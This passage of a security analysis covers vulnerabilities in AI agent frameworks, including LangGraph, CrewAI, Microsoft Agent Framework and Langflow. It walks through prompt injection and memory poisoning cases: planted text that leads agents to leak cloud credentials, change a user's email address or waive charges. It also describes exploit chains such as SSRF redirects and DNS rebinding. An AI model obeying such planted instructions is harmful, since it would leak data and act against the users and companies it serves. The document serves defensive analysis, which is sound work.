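The forged row exists only in the results of that one query and never enters the database, so an investigator who later examined the stored checkpoints would find nothing wrong with them. The attack also involves no prompt injection, since no model reads anything that passes between the application and the database.

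The command runs with the permissions of the agent's process, so it can reach the same keys and customer records as code that escapes from restricted Python. According to Check Point, an attacker could also read past conversations and gain a starting point inside the company's network. How much an attacker can do on a particular server depends on what its developer has connected to it.

### Conditions for the attack, and the fixes

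The chain worked only if a developer ran LangGraph on their own server with the SQLite checkpointer, offered some way to fetch checkpoint history, and let untrusted people choose the filter's key as well as its value. LangChain's managed service, LangSmith Deployment, was safe because it uses PostgreSQL and doesn't let customers choose another checkpointer. Check Point cites LangGraph's 46.5 million monthly downloads, but that figure covers the whole framework. The SQLite checkpointer is a separate package, and many applications that use it will never have exposed the filter.

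LangChain also argued in its advisory that people who are allowed to choose arbitrary filter keys probably have legitimate access to the checkpoint database already, so the SQL injection may not give them anything new. This is a fair point about a tool for a company's own engineers. It applies less well to the advisory's example of vulnerable code, a web address where a user supplies a field name and a value to search for. A customer who can search their own history isn't entitled to read everyone else's. If the decoder flaw is also present, even someone who already has full read access to the database gains the ability to run commands on the server.

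The Redis checkpointer, which stores snapshots in a different kind of database, had a related flaw, CVE-2026-27022. Porat calls it SQL injection, but GitLab's *CVE-2026-27022* (2026) places it in LangGraph's JavaScript package and describes an injection into RediSearch, the search language for Redis. LangGraph did not escape keys or values in these searches. According to the record, an attacker could bypass access controls, the severity score is 6.5, and version 1.0.2 fixes the flaw. Check Point's summary says the whole chain was exploitable with either SQLite or Redis. The claim about Redis looks too broad, because Porat's technical account demonstrates the chain only for SQLite and the msgpack flaw is in the Python version of LangGraph.

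Porat reported all three flaws to LangChain on November 19, 2025. LangChain fixed the SQLite filter on December 10 in langgraph-checkpoint-sqlite 3.0.1, which was enough to break the chain, and fixed the Redis flaw in February 2026. It published its advisory on the msgpack decoder on March 5. GitHub's copy, *GHSA-G48C-2WQR-H844* (2026), lists langgraph 1.0.10 as the fixed version. Porat waited until June 11 to publish the method. In the meantime, other researchers had independently found both halves of the chain, so they can't have been very hard to find. LangChain said in March that it had no evidence of anyone using the decoder flaw in a real attack.

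The March fix adds a strict mode to the decoder, but developers have to switch it on. In strict mode, the decoder rebuilds only a built-in set of safe types, such as dates and decimal numbers, plus types that the developer lists. LangGraph can also work out much of that list from the application's state definitions. Without strict mode, the decoder logs a warning when it finds an unregistered type and then rebuilds it anyway, as LangChain's *allowed_msgpack_modules* confirms. LangChain presumably chose this to avoid breaking applications that save their own types. If a team installed 1.0.10 and changed nothing else, a scanner would report that the flaw was gone, while the decoder still accepted types that nobody had approved.

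LangGraph has had several flaws of this kind besides the one fixed in langgraph-checkpoint 3.0. OSV's *CVE-2026-27794* (2026) covers unsafe deserialization in LangGraph's cache. Before version 4.0.0 of the same package, an attacker with write access to the cache could exploit it. Porat had also examined the checkpointer's JSON format and concluded that it did not lead to code execution, but five days after that article appeared, LangChain disclosed that the format could. OSV's *CVE-2026-48775* (2026) lists 4.1.1 as the fixed version and says an attacker must be able to alter stored checkpoints. Each fix dealt with one format or storage layer, but all the flaws arose because LangGraph's saved data could name the objects to build and the code that read it trusted those names.

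### What the separate scores miss

| Flaw | What the attacker needs, as scored | What the attacker gains, as scored | CVSS |
|---|---|---|---|
| SQLite filter key (CVE-2025-67644) | Local access and an ordinary account | Mainly other users' data | 7.3 |
| msgpack decoder (CVE-2026-28277) | A place on a nearby network and high privileges | Full control of the application's process | 6.8 |
| Both together | A request to an exposed history function | Full control of the application's process | No score in either advisory |

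Neither score is critical, and GitHub labels the decoder flaw "moderate". Its score is low because it assumes the attacker first needs privileged write access to the checkpoint store, which LangChain says would already be a serious incident in most deployments. On a server that still has the filter flaw, an attacker doesn't need that access, because the decoder accepts whatever the query returns, even a row that was never saved. The advisory's statement that exploitation requires altering stored checkpoints is therefore wrong for those servers.

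A single flaw that let anyone with an ordinary account take full control of a server over a network would normally score 8.8 on CVSS, or 9.8 if no account was needed. An organisation that repairs critical flaws within days and moderate ones within months would treat the two flaws combined very differently from each one alone. Adding or averaging their scores wouldn't help, because one flaw supplies the precondition for the other, and a CVSS score doesn't record preconditions in a way that lets anyone match one flaw to another.

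The scores also depend on some debatable answers. LangChain rated the filter flaw as needing local access, although its example of vulnerable code is a web address. Changing that answer to network access would raise the score from 7.3 to 8.5. Outside scorers also disagreed. The US National Vulnerability Database gave the same flaw 7.8, according to vuln.today's *LangGraph SQLite Checkpoint CVE-2025-67644* (2025). PT Security's *PT-2026-23498 · Langgraph · Langgraph* (2026) lists the decoder flaw at 7.2, assuming that an attacker can reach it over any network.

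A separate assessment by CISA came closer. MITRE's *CVE-2026-28277* (2026) includes CISA's judgement of March 6, 2026 that the decoder flaw had a "total" technical impact, that nobody was known to be exploiting it, and that an attack would be hard to automate. Someone who considered impact separately from likelihood would at least have seen how bad the result could be. But CISA made that judgement three months before Porat published the chain, and such a record stays useful only if someone updates it.

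LangChain had reasons to score the flaws separately. Its customers could break the chain by installing the December fix, and by March it was accurate to say that an updated server had no known route to the decoder. If vendors scored every flaw as though another were still open, nearly all unsafe deserialization would count as critical, and the scores would no longer help people decide what to repair first. Check Point, which argues that the danger came from chaining, sells red-team services that look for chains, but readers can check its argument against LangChain's two advisories, which contain everything needed to see how the flaws fit together. *Microsoft warns AI agents are being 'AutoJack'-ed by browsing untrusted websites* (Fadilpašić, 2026) reports that Microsoft has described a similar case in its own software, in which three minor flaws combined into remote code execution.

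In practice, how much a moderate flaw matters to a team running an agent depends on whether anything else in its application could supply the missing precondition. For the decoder flaw, that could be another injection, a leaked database password, or a backup that too many people can edit. The December fix closed only the route that Porat used.

### One user's payload and another user's rewind

In Microsoft Agent Framework, one user's injected content put a malicious payload into data that the framework itself saved as a checkpoint, so the attacker did not need a vulnerability in the database query. When another user rewound a session to an earlier point, the framework deserialized the checkpoint, and the payload could run on the server. Porat and Tal presented this flaw at the Black Hat security conference in August 2026, as part of Check Point's wider audit of agent frameworks. *The Runtime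 Is the Bug* (morphic, 2026) summarises the flaw from a report in The Register, a technology news site.

In this case, an attacker could get data into the checkpoint store without the privileged access that LangChain, defending its decoder, said an attacker would need. An agent constantly writes to its own checkpoint store, and much of what it writes comes from strangers. Passwords and access rules on the store would not have stopped the attack, because the framework was authorised to write there and did so normally.

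Microsoft paid $10,000 for the report but issued no CVE, because the framework was not yet in general release. The details are hard to check without a public advisory, and it isn't safe to assume that many companies were exposed. Tal told Nexus Podcast that Microsoft responded by reworking how the framework serializes its state.

The current Python version uses pickle, the format notorious for this problem, for objects that JSON can't hold. Microsoft limits the danger with a restricted unpickler, which checks each type named in the data against a list before building it. The list contains basic Python types and the framework's own, and developers can add theirs. Any other type stops the load with an error. This is stricter than LangGraph's default, which logs a warning and continues, but it means an application can break if its developer forgets to register a type.

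At first, however, this protection depended on where a developer stored the checkpoints. Local disk storage already used the restricted reader by default, but Microsoft's changelog shows that storage in Cosmos DB, the company's cloud database, did so only after version 1.0.1 of April 9, 2026. Microsoft recommends local files for development and Cosmos DB for production, so the production option had the weaker default.

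A list of permitted types also protects a program only if the types on it are safe. LangChain had such a list when Porat found LangGrinch, and the class that sent web requests was on it. Whoever maintains the list has to know what each class does when a program creates an instance of it, and a later release can change that behavior. Agent Framework also marks its pickled values with reserved keys, so its developers have to escape ordinary data that contains those keys, as LangChain's developers had to.

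### Delayed execution and poisoned memory

News coverage of the Black Hat findings tended to group several attacks on an agent's memory together. ThreatCluster's *Black Hat USA 2026 Reveals New AI Agent Exploitation Threats* (2026), for example, lists "delayed-execution injection" and "persistent memory poisoning" among the ways to hijack agents through a framework's internals. Both can occur without unsafe deserialization, so a stricter decoder won't necessarily prevent them.

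In delayed execution, an attacker plants something in one turn or session that takes effect in a later one, possibly for a different user. The Agent Framework flaw worked this way, because the payload stayed in the checkpoint until someone rewound the session. Execution was not delayed in the LangGraph chain, where the forged row and the command it triggered were part of the same request. A delay makes an attack harder to trace, because logs from the time of the damage may record only an employee reopening an old conversation.

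Persistent memory poisoning plants false information or instructions that the model will read later. Suppose a customer tells a phone company's agent that head office has approved free repairs on their account, and the agent adds this to its long-term notes. A month later, the framework correctly loads the note as text and includes it in the prompt, and the model relies on the note to waive a repair charge. The attack lasted across sessions, but the framework never called a function it should not have called.

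One way to tell the two problems apart is to ask whether the attack would still work if the framework loaded every saved value as plain text. LangGrinch, the LangGraph chain and the Agent Framework payload would all fail, because the framework would no longer build objects or call functions named in the data. The note about free repairs would still work. To stop it, the application must track who supplied each note and check a claim like this one against company records before acting on it.

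Poisoned memory is a practical attack, one of four against agents that separate research teams demonstrated within ten days in July 2026 (Constantin, *AI agent security*, 2026). There is less evidence about how often criminals use it. *Your AI Agent Will Be Compromised* (SmarterArticles, 2026), a post on a commentator's blog that draws on Check Point's annual report, says attackers have moved on to planting malicious configuration files that agents load and trust from one session to the next. If such a file contains instructions for the model to read, it is poisoned memory, but if it names a program that the agent starts automatically, the attacker can run code without having to manipulate the model.

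Both problems can occur in the same store. Even with a strict decoder, an attacker who can edit saved checkpoints can change the role on a message, because the altered checkpoint still contains only permitted types. A company can remove an unsafe decoder by updating the framework and changing its settings, but someone still has to find and delete every poisoned note.

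## When tools and loaders reach files, networks and databases

An agent framework can leak private data to an attacker even if it loads its saved state safely and never runs model-written code. Most tools need a value that determines where they act, such as an address for a web fetch, a file name for a file reader, or a query for a database tool. An attacker who can influence that value can make the tool fetch, open or search the wrong thing, even though the tool is working as its developer wrote it. The same applies to document loaders, the framework components that read files and web pages so that a model can use their contents.

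The attacker benefits because the tool acts with the application's permissions. A customer can't connect to the phone company's billing server, but the support agent may run inside the company's network, where it can connect. Security engineers call such a program a confused deputy because it uses its own authority on behalf of someone who has less.

### Requests from inside the network

Server-side request forgery (SSRF) means making a server send requests to addresses the attacker cannot reach directly. Companies often leave internal services without passwords because they assume anyone who can connect is trusted. That assumption fails if an agent on the same network will fetch any address it receives.

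On a rented cloud machine, the most valuable target is usually the metadata service. The big cloud providers run this service to give programs temporary credentials, for example to read the company's stored files, so developers don't have to save passwords on the machine. The credentials allow whatever the company lets that machine do. The service has a fixed address that only the machine itself can reach. In the older version of Amazon's service, a program can get the credentials with an ordinary web request, the kind a web-fetching tool sends. *GHSA 8f4v xfm9 3244*, an advisory on an agent's crawling tool, describes a web page with an injected instruction that leads the agent to collect and leak these credentials. The attacker can then use them to move through the rest of the company's cloud account.

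In 2023, LangChain's recursive URL loader, which starts from one web page and follows its links, had a request forgery flaw (CVE-2023-46229). Before version 0.0.317, a page on a public site could link to an internal server, and the loader would follow the link and return what it found. Palo Alto Networks researchers demonstrated the problem using LangChain's sitemap loader, which fetches every address in a site's published list of its pages. Exploiting either loader doesn't require tricking a model, because the owner of the outside site only has to add an internal address to a page or sitemap.

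The obvious fix is to keep a crawl on the site where it began, but LangChain's recursive loader could fail to do this because it compared addresses as text. An address at the made-up domain example.completely.different starts with the same characters as one at example.com, so the loader treated it as part of the same site. LangChain fixed this second flaw, CVE-2024-0243, in version 0.1.0.

CrewAI's request forgery flaw, CVE-2026-2286, was in its search tools for retrieval-augmented generation (RAG), in which an application finds passages relevant to a question and adds them to the prompt. An agent can give such a tool a web address at runtime, and the tool fetches the page and searches its text. CrewAI did not properly check the address, so a prompt injection could supply an internal one, and the tool would return that page to the model as a search result.

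*CVE-2026-2286* (2026), from Spain's national cybersecurity institute, INCIBE, lists a severity of 9.8. A score that high normally means that an attacker can read, change and shut down everything, but the description mentions only obtaining content. If scored only for loss of confidentiality, the flaw would get 7.5. The 9.8 might still be right for a cloud machine with powerful credentials, but it would be far too high for a machine with none.

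Snyk's *Server-side Request Forgery (SSRF) Affecting crewai package* (2026) gives 1.14.0 as the fixed version, and CrewAI's notes for that release list new protections against request forgery and path traversal. CrewAI told the CERT Coordination Center that more than 20 tools now use a central check that blocks private, internal and metadata addresses.

The new check had a gap of its own. It looked up the address once, confirmed that it was public, and passed the original URL on to the code that would fetch it. NVD's *CVE-2026-62240 Detail* (2026) describes two ways to exploit this:

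- With a redirect, the attacker supplies a URL on a public server, which passes the check. The server then replies that the page has moved to an internal address. Web clients commonly follow redirects automatically, so the tool goes to the internal address without a second check.
- With DNS rebinding, the attacker uses a domain they control. DNS is the system that translates domain names into numerical addresses, and the domain's owner decides what it answers. The attacker's domain can resolve to a public address during the check and to an internal one moments later, when the tool connects.

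CrewAI's *Changelog* (2026) shows that the company closed the redirect bypass in 1.15.1 on June 26, five weeks after it had declared Porat's findings fixed. NVD treats that release as the fix for both methods, but its changelog entry mentions only redirects. The changelog first lists a check on every redirect and on the connected machine's IP address under 1.15.17, on August 19. Checking that address defeats rebinding because earlier DNS answers no longer matter. A cautious team would therefore treat 1.15.17 as the minimum version.

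PraisonAI, another open-source agent framework, had similar gaps in several places. GitLab's *GHSA-6h9p-93hq-q7h6* (2026) describes a scraping tool that checked the first address but not the addresses it was redirected to. SecureLayer7's *CVE-2026-55524* describes both the redirect and the rebinding problem in a separate crawling tool. PraisonAI's scraping guard also recognised internal addresses only when they were written as numbers, so a domain name that pointed to an internal address got through. An earlier fix had only made the guard recognise more numeric formats. According to GitLab, a different file in the same package already looked up domain names correctly.

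That kind of inconsistency appears to be common. Christopher Lusk audited nine frameworks, filed 18 advisories and described the results in *What I Learned Auditing 9 AI Agent Frameworks* (2025). Most of the bugs arose because a check on one route through the code was missing from a parallel one. Request forgery was the most common class of flaw. Lusk found nothing to report in CrewAI, where Porat found four flaws. The post is dated April 2025 but discusses OpenClaw, which took that name only in 2026, so Lusk may have examined CrewAI after the first repairs.

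### File names in prompts and tool calls

Path traversal means using a crafted file name to read or write outside the intended folder. The attacker usually repeats `../`, which means "parent folder", until the path leaves the intended folder, or gives an absolute path.

LangChain's functions for loading saved prompts, `load_prompt()` and `load_prompt_from_config()`, had a vulnerability, CVE-2026-34070. Developers can save a prompt as a configuration file. If the prompt contains worked examples for the model to imitate, the configuration can either include them or name a separate file that holds them. The functions opened whichever file the configuration named, without checking where that file was.

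Cyera illustrates the danger with a platform where users share prompt templates. An attacker uploads a template for formatting customer support replies, but its examples field points to the server's Docker configuration file, which can contain registry passwords. When someone loads the template, LangChain reads that file and inserts its contents where the examples should go. In Cyera's scenario, another user loads the template, so the passwords would first appear in that user's session. The attacker would probably do better to load it personally, but would still need the application to display the finished prompt or the model to repeat the passwords.

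The functions opened only text files for templates and only JSON or YAML files for examples. Cyera argues that this hardly limits an attacker, because organisations keep their most sensitive settings in those formats. That is fair for Docker settings and for the configuration of Kubernetes, a system that manages containers. Two of Cyera's other examples fit less well, because Amazon's standard credentials file has no extension and Terraform, a tool for setting up cloud infrastructure, normally saves its state with its own extension.

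Cyera also calls the functions public and documented, while LangChain calls them undocumented and superseded in the official advisory text reproduced in GitLab's *CVE-2026-34070* (2026). An application was vulnerable only if it passed them configurations that outsiders could influence. A team that loaded only its own prompts was not exposed, so the advisory's score of 7.5 fits something like Cyera's sharing platform much better than a typical application.

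LangChain fixed the flaw on March 26, 2026 in langchain-core 1.2.22 and plans to remove the functions in version 2.0.0. According to Corgea's *LangChain Core has Path Traversal vulnerabilites in legacy `load_prompt` functions*, the fix rejects full paths and parent-folder sequences unless the developer opts out for trusted input. The advisory credits four reporters, including Cyera's Vladimir Tokarev. MITRE's *CVE 2026 34070* (2026) shows that Red Hat had to update two of its own products, Ansible Automation Platform and OpenShift AI. A company could therefore have been running the vulnerable code without installing LangChain itself.

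An attacker could exploit CrewAI's file-reading flaw, CVE-2026-2285, through prompt injection, without uploading a configuration. The JSON loader tool read files without checking their paths, so an injected prompt could get the agent to name a file on the server. CERT.hr's *CVE-2026-2285* (2026) gives the flaw the same 7.5 severity score as LangChain's, also assuming that the attacker needs no account. CERT/CC warns that attackers could use this flaw to steal credentials from disk and the request forgery to steal them from an internal service.

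CrewAI added its central path check together with its URL check, but had to fix other tools separately. It fixed path traversal in its file-writing tool on March 23, in version 1.11.1. Unsafe writing is often worse than unsafe reading, because an attacker who can replace a program file may get their own code to run, as in Semantic Kernel's download helper. On June 25, CrewAI 1.15.0 fixed a traversal flaw in how it unpacked archives of "skills", reusable instructions for agents. The flaw involved symbolic links, which are file-system entries that point to another location. A link with a harmless name inside the permitted folder can lead outside it.

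### Queries that the model writes

Parameter binding is a reliable defence against ordinary SQL injection. In a query that finds a customer's orders, for example, the developer writes a placeholder for the customer number and sends the number to the database separately. The database works out the structure of the command before it uses the value, so the value cannot alter the command. LangGraph's checkpoint search was vulnerable because its developers bound the values but not the keys.

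Binding also works only for values. Databases generally don't accept a placeholder for a table name, so a tool that lets its caller choose the table has to check the name another way, such as against a list of real tables. CrewAI fixed how its MySQL search tool validates table names in version 1.15.16, on August 13, 2026.

A tool that answers plain-language questions from a database has no fixed query to protect. Suppose a manager at the phone company asks how many phones customers returned in March. The model reads a description of the tables and writes an SQL command, which the framework sends to the database. Binding "March" as a parameter wouldn't prevent an attack, because an attacker who influences the model can change which tables the command reads, which conditions it applies, and whether it reads or deletes data. The altered command is still valid SQL, so the database has no way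 to detect the change.

In *From Prompt Injections to SQL Injection Attacks*, Pedro and colleagues (2023) describe prompt-to-SQL injection, in which a prompt makes a chatbot run harmful database queries. They built a job-listings website with a LangChain chatbot that could query its database, and they tested attacks on seven language models. With LangChain's default prompts, a user could delete a table or see its contents just by asking the chatbot. The researchers then told the model to run only queries that read data and to keep to the current user's records, but carefully worded requests got around both instructions.

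Indirect attacks are harder to prevent. An attacker posts a job advertisement that contains instructions for the model. Storing the advertisement with parameter binding doesn't stop the attack, because the text is harmless to the database. It takes effect when another user asks the chatbot about jobs and the model reads the advertisement in the query's results. In one test, the planted text made the chatbot give a false answer. In another, where the agent could run several queries in turn, the text led it to replace a user's email address with the attacker's, which would let the attacker take over the account.

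CVE-2024-8309, issued in 2024, describes this kind of problem in LangChain version 0.2.5. The affected component, GraphCypherQAChain, has a model write queries in Cypher, the language of the Neo4j graph database, which stores records as nodes and the relationships between them. According to the CVE, an attacker could use prompt injection to read, change or delete data, including data belonging to other customers of the same service.

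The fix, in the 0.3 series of the langchain-community package, prevents the chain from starting unless the developer sets an option acknowledging that it can make dangerous requests. The error message includes an instruction to limit the database account's permissions. Once the developer sets the option, the model can write the same queries as before. LangChain generally treats database permissions as the developer's responsibility, and this option requires the developer to accept the risk explicitly.

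### A PDF that attacks the parser

Check Point found that CrewAI could be vulnerable even when an agent read the file it was supposed to read. Shahar Tal told Nexus Podcast that an attacker only had to get an agent to read or sort through a malicious PDF, because CrewAI passed it to a vulnerable parser that had been around since 2005.

CrewAI's developers called a function that extracts text, but PDF is a complicated format, and the library also processed images and fonts, decompressed data, and handled the actions that a PDF can contain. Tal doubts that the developers realised how much code they were exposing to strangers' files.

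Tal lists memory corruption, including use-after-free bugs, among the audit's findings. Such bugs are common in older libraries written in C or C++, where programmers manage memory themselves. In a use-after-free, a program frees a piece of memory but keeps a reference to it. A crafted file may be able to make the program put new data there and then use the old reference. The program then treats the attacker's data as its own, which can crash it or, in the worst case, let the attacker choose what code runs next. Tal doesn't explicitly connect such bugs to the PDF parser, but code that handles images and fonts is a likely place for them.

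The parser has to process the file before the model can read it, so the damage may already have happened. Better training against prompt injection would not help here, nor would filtering the extracted text.

The number of CrewAI users at risk is hard to judge. Tal named no library, CVE or fixed version in the interview, and *Black Hat 2026* (2026), a technical blog post published the day after the talk, lists details of the CrewAI findings as pending. CrewAI updated pypdf, a PDF library, for security reasons in March and September, but those updates probably fixed a different problem, because pypdf is written in Python, which manages memory automatically.

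### What each repair leaves open

| Repair | What it prevents | What remains possible |
|---|---|---|
| Blocking internal addresses | Requests to private networks and the metadata service | Sending data to any public server, including the attacker's |
| Allowing only listed addresses | Requests to every other site | Malicious text on a listed site, or misuse of its forms |
| Normalising file paths | Names that lead outside the permitted folder | Reading anything inside that folder |
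| Using a read-only database account | Deleting or changing records | Reading every record the account can see, and overloading the database with slow queries |
| Isolating the document parser | A parser exploit that reaches the agent's keys and files | Prompt injection in the extracted text |

CrewAI's URL check blocks internal addresses but allows public ones. A list of permitted addresses is much stricter and would suit the phone company's support agent, which might need only a few company sites. It won't work for an agent that researches subjects across the web. Someone also has to remove expired domains from the list, which Salesforce had not done before ForcedLeak.

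The developer can add protection outside the framework in case its check misses something. A firewall can stop the agent's machine from connecting to internal services it doesn't need. Amazon's newer metadata service requires a program to obtain a token with a different type of request, then send it in a special header. This stops a tool that can only fetch a URL, even if an attacker redirects it to the right address, but it doesn't stop a tool that lets the model choose the request type and headers.

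CrewAI also lets developers turn off its checks through an environment variable, `CREWAI_TOOLS_ALLOW_UNSAFE_PATHS`. Despite the name, it disables the URL checks as well as the path checks. A developer who sets it to let an agent open files in a shared folder may unknowingly restore the agent's access to the metadata service.

For files, normalisation means resolving a name to its full path, including any parent-folder sequences and symbolic links, and then confirming that the path lies inside the permitted folder. LangChain's fix, as Corgea describes it, rejects suspicious names, but this alone doesn't show where a symbolic link leads. Even a thorough check can fail if an attacker swaps the file for a link after the check and before the tool opens it. And if the phone company keeps every customer's invoices in one folder, a correct path check will still let one customer's request open another's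 invoice, so the application also has to check who owns the file.

A read-only database account has the same limitation. It would have prevented the deletions and the changed email address in the job-listings experiments, but not the disclosure of other users' records. Pedro and colleagues dealt with that by rewriting each query so that it could read only the current user's rows, whatever the model had written. Some databases can enforce a similar rule themselves if the application supplies the user's identity and the model can't change it. Neither method stops the job advertisement from producing a false answer, because the user is allowed to read the advertisement and the query that retrieves it is legitimate.

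## Exposed agent servers and tool calls the model never made

Most attacks described so far reach a framework through something it reads, such as a prompt, a web page or a saved checkpoint. Several frameworks also come with a server that takes commands directly. Langflow is built around one, and Google's ADK and Microsoft's AutoGen have browser-based tools for building and testing agents. When a developer adds a block or presses a button to run the agent, the browser sends a request to the server, which saves or runs the agent's code.

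The server does the same for anyone else whose requests it accepts. An attacker who can reach it doesn't need prompt injection, since they can write an agent that does what they want and have the server run it. As with any web application, protection depends mainly on who can connect and whether the server checks a login before it acts. Both are easy to neglect in a tool that starts out on one developer's laptop. CrowdSec, which sells threat data collected from its users' machines, points out in *CVE-2026-33497* (2026) that the people running Langflow are usually developers rather than a security team, and that an internal prototype often ends up with a public address.

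### Running users' code is Langflow's job

Langflow lets users write their own blocks in Python, so its server is meant to run code. The security vendor depthfirst, which found one of the vulnerabilities described below, explains in *Unauthenticated RCE in Langflow* (2026) that running code from logged-in users is the product's core feature. The vulnerabilities are in routes that let people without an account supply the code.

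One such route was a function that checked the code in a custom block for errors. Before Langflow 1.3.0, it accepted code from anyone and ran part of it during the check. The flaw, CVE-2025-3248, became public on April 7, 2025 with a severity of 9.8, and CISA added it to the KEV catalog on May 5, according to the vulnerability tracker cvemon's page *CVE-2025-3248* (2025). In MITRE's *Langflow < 1.3.0 Unauthenticated RCE via /api/v1/validate/code*, CISA assessed that attackers were actively using the flaw and could automate the attack, and it rated the technical impact as total. Attackers can repeat an automated attack with little effort against every exposed server that a scan finds. CISA also rated the impact of LangGraph's decoder flaw as total, but judged that one hard to automate.

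The repair put a login in front of the code check. The next flaw, CVE-2026-33017, couldn't be fixed that way because it was in a function that had to stay public. Langflow users can publish a flow, such as a chatbot on a company website, and visitors have to be able to run it without an account. According to Rapid7, another security vendor, a visitor's request could include a copy of the flow's definition, and the server would use that copy instead of the stored one. Since the definition contains the Python code for each block, visitors could replace the company's code with their own. The server ran some of this code while still assembling the flow, according to the advisory in OSV. Rapid7 lists every version before 1.9.0 as affected.

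IBM, which handles Langflow's vulnerability reports, disclosed a similar flaw in August 2026. Langflow can make an agent available to other agents through a protocol called A2A. The other public routes that run flows used a guard function to block code execution, but IBM found that the A2A route did not. The flaw, CVE-2026-19286, affected only servers where someone had turned on A2A and published an agent that required no authentication. Lusk's audit found many gaps of this kind.

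Attackers could also get in by stealing the secret key that Langflow uses to sign login tokens. Langflow shows profile pictures on its login screen, so the server must deliver them before anyone logs in. In versions before 1.7.1, the code that delivers them had a path traversal flaw, CVE-2026-33497, that let a single request read any file Langflow could open, including the one containing the key. With the key, an attacker could create a valid token for any account, including an administrator's, and then use Langflow's code-running feature normally.

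GitHub scored this flaw 8.7 and the National Vulnerability Database scored it 7.5, using different versions of CVSS. Neither score is critical, although the stolen key gives an attacker as much control as the flaws rated 9.8 do. Upgrading doesn't cancel a stolen key, so CrowdSec tells operators to replace the key as well. Langflow's first fix compared file paths as text, a shortcut that had already failed in LangChain's web crawler. Version 1.9.0 instead checks whether one path actually lies inside another.

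A separate flaw in Langflow's file upload function, CVE-2026-5027, let an attacker write files to arbitrary locations on the server (Sandle, *Langflow flaw*, 2026). Depending on which files Langflow has permission to overwrite, this can also let the attacker run code.

### A login that let everyone in

Langflow has a setting called automatic login, which signs in every visitor as a superuser without asking for a password. It was on by default through version 1.12.8, even though its description in the source code warns that it "bypasses authentication and should only be used in development environments". The setting saves some trouble for one person trying out Langflow on a laptop, but on a server that other people can reach, it defeats the login requirement added by the 2025 repair.

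In July 2026, IBM published CVE-2026-9103, a flaw in the function behind automatic login in versions 1.0.0 through 1.10.0. The function gave a long-lived superuser token to any caller on the network. cvemon's *CVE-2026-9103* (2026) explains how attackers combined it with CVE-2026-8481, a separate flaw in the function that checks custom code. They first requested a token, then used it to submit Python, which the server ran.

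This Langflow combination has its own identifier, CVE-2026-9198. Nobody assigned one to the combination of the two LangGraph flaws, so their combined effect never received a score. According to the security company Field Effect, CISA added the Langflow combination to the KEV catalog on August 4, 2026. That was 15 months after CISA listed the original flaw in the same code-checking function.

Even a Langflow server that wasn't on the internet could be at risk. The affected versions also had permissive cross-origin settings, which determine whether a page from one website may read replies from another server. A malicious page open in a developer's browser might therefore have been able to get a superuser token from a Langflow server running on the same computer.

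Version 1.10.1 was meant to fix the vulnerability. The commentator Rod Trent writes in *MCP as the New Attack Surface* (2026) that the earlier fixes had shortened the life of the tokens, but the server still gave sessions to anonymous callers. Shorter-lived tokens limit the damage when someone steals one, but do little against an attacker who can request another whenever the last one expires.

In a bulletin on October 28, 2026, IBM disclosed two Langflow flaws with severity scores of 9.8 that anyone could exploit without an account. CVE-2026-93680 lets attackers bypass authentication, and CVE-2026-110186 lets them run arbitrary code. The Hacker News' *Critical Langflow Flaws Could Let Unauthenticated Attackers Run Code on Servers* (2026) quotes IBM's description of one flaw in the bulletin as "an incomplete remediation of an auto-login security control". IBM says another can be exploited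 through the Model Context Protocol (MCP), the interface Langflow uses to offer its flows as tools to other AI applications.

Trent's reconstruction of the attack has three steps:

1. The attacker asks the automatic login for a session and receives one with superuser rights.
2. The attacker uses that session to connect to Langflow's MCP interface and list the tools it offers, some of which create and run flows.
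3. The attacker creates or edits a flow so that it contains a block with their own Python code, and Langflow executes the block on the server.

IBM's bulletin doesn't say whether a server with automatic login turned off is also vulnerable. The public evidence doesn't settle the question, because a published test for CVE-2026-93680 was tried only on version 1.8.4 with automatic login on. The test lists the server's tools without credentials but stops before running any code. Operators who have turned off automatic login therefore can't assume they are safe.

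The two flaws affect every release from 1.0.0 through 1.12.8, and IBM offers no workaround. Version 1.13.0, released on October 22, fixes them and turns automatic login off by default. Version 1.12.8 came out the same day and still has both flaws, so a team that installed the newest 1.12 release would have remained exposed. Users who have never had a password can lock themselves out if they don't prepare their accounts before upgrading to 1.13.0, which may help explain why the default took so long to change.

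One flaw in the same bulletin does involve a model. Someone with a low-privileged account could get Langflow's built-in assistant to generate or submit a block that runs operating system commands. IBM scored this flaw, CVE-2026-110193, at 8.8, and version 1.13.0 fixes it too. A day after the bulletin, IBM published records for 29 other Langflow flaws.

On December 3, IBM published CVE-2026-127067, which affects all Langflow versions through 1.13.0, so upgrading to 1.13.0 was no longer enough. Langflow did not separate its storage for users from its storage for flows, so someone with an account could read or change data they had no right to. cvemon's *CVE-2026-127067* (2026) lists 1.13.1 as a fixed version. This flaw is less urgent than the October pair because the attacker needs an account, but that requirement may not stop anyone on a server that still has automatic login turned on.

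### Attacks on decoys and live servers

Most of the public evidence that attackers target agent frameworks comes from Langflow, a highly visible project with more than 145,000 GitHub stars by March 2026. When the Langflow vulnerability CVE-2026-33017 was disclosed on March 17, 2026, the security vendor Sysdig was running honeypots, which are decoy servers meant to attract attackers. *Critical Langflow RCE vulnerability exploited within 20 hours* (SC Media, 2026) reports that Sysdig saw the first attempt within 20 hours of the disclosure and the first successful theft of sensitive data just under 25 hours after it.

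The 20 hours run from the official disclosure, but attackers may have had longer, because depthfirst's account of the same public-flow function is dated February 10, five weeks earlier. CrowdSec dates version 1.9.0 to April 14, so if Rapid7's list of affected versions is right, there was no fixed release for the first four weeks after disclosure. During that time, operators could protect a server only by restricting who could reach it.

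GitHub published the advisory for CVE-2026-33497, the profile-picture flaw, on March 20, and a template that lets a popular scanning tool test for the flaw appeared on July 13. CrowdSec recorded the first matching request on August 19. By August 31, it had counted 275 internet addresses sending such requests. Activity peaked on August 28, with 127 reports from 72 sources, and had mostly stopped two days later.

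CrowdSec concludes that the attacks began five months after the advisory came out. But it acknowledges that it could easily have missed earlier attacks, because it released its rule for detecting these requests only on August 3. It also notes that the figure of 275 counts attempts, not successful break-ins. Of the 251 addresses for which it had more detail, 157 belonged to Amazon's cloud region in Dublin, which CrowdSec says suggests that a few operators were renting many machines. It suspects that the attackers were collecting signing keys to use later, in which case the danger could have continued after the requests stopped.

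On September 1, Arghire reported in *Hackers Start Exploiting Critical Langflow Vulnerability* (2026) that attackers were using CVE-2026-0768, which lets people without an account run Python on the server. According to The Hacker News, the KEV catalog listed six Langflow flaws at the end of October, and the most recent was still the combination added in August. CISA had therefore not added a Langflow entry in response to Arghire's report or CrowdSec's data. An organisation that urgently repairs only catalogued flaws would have postponed both fixes.

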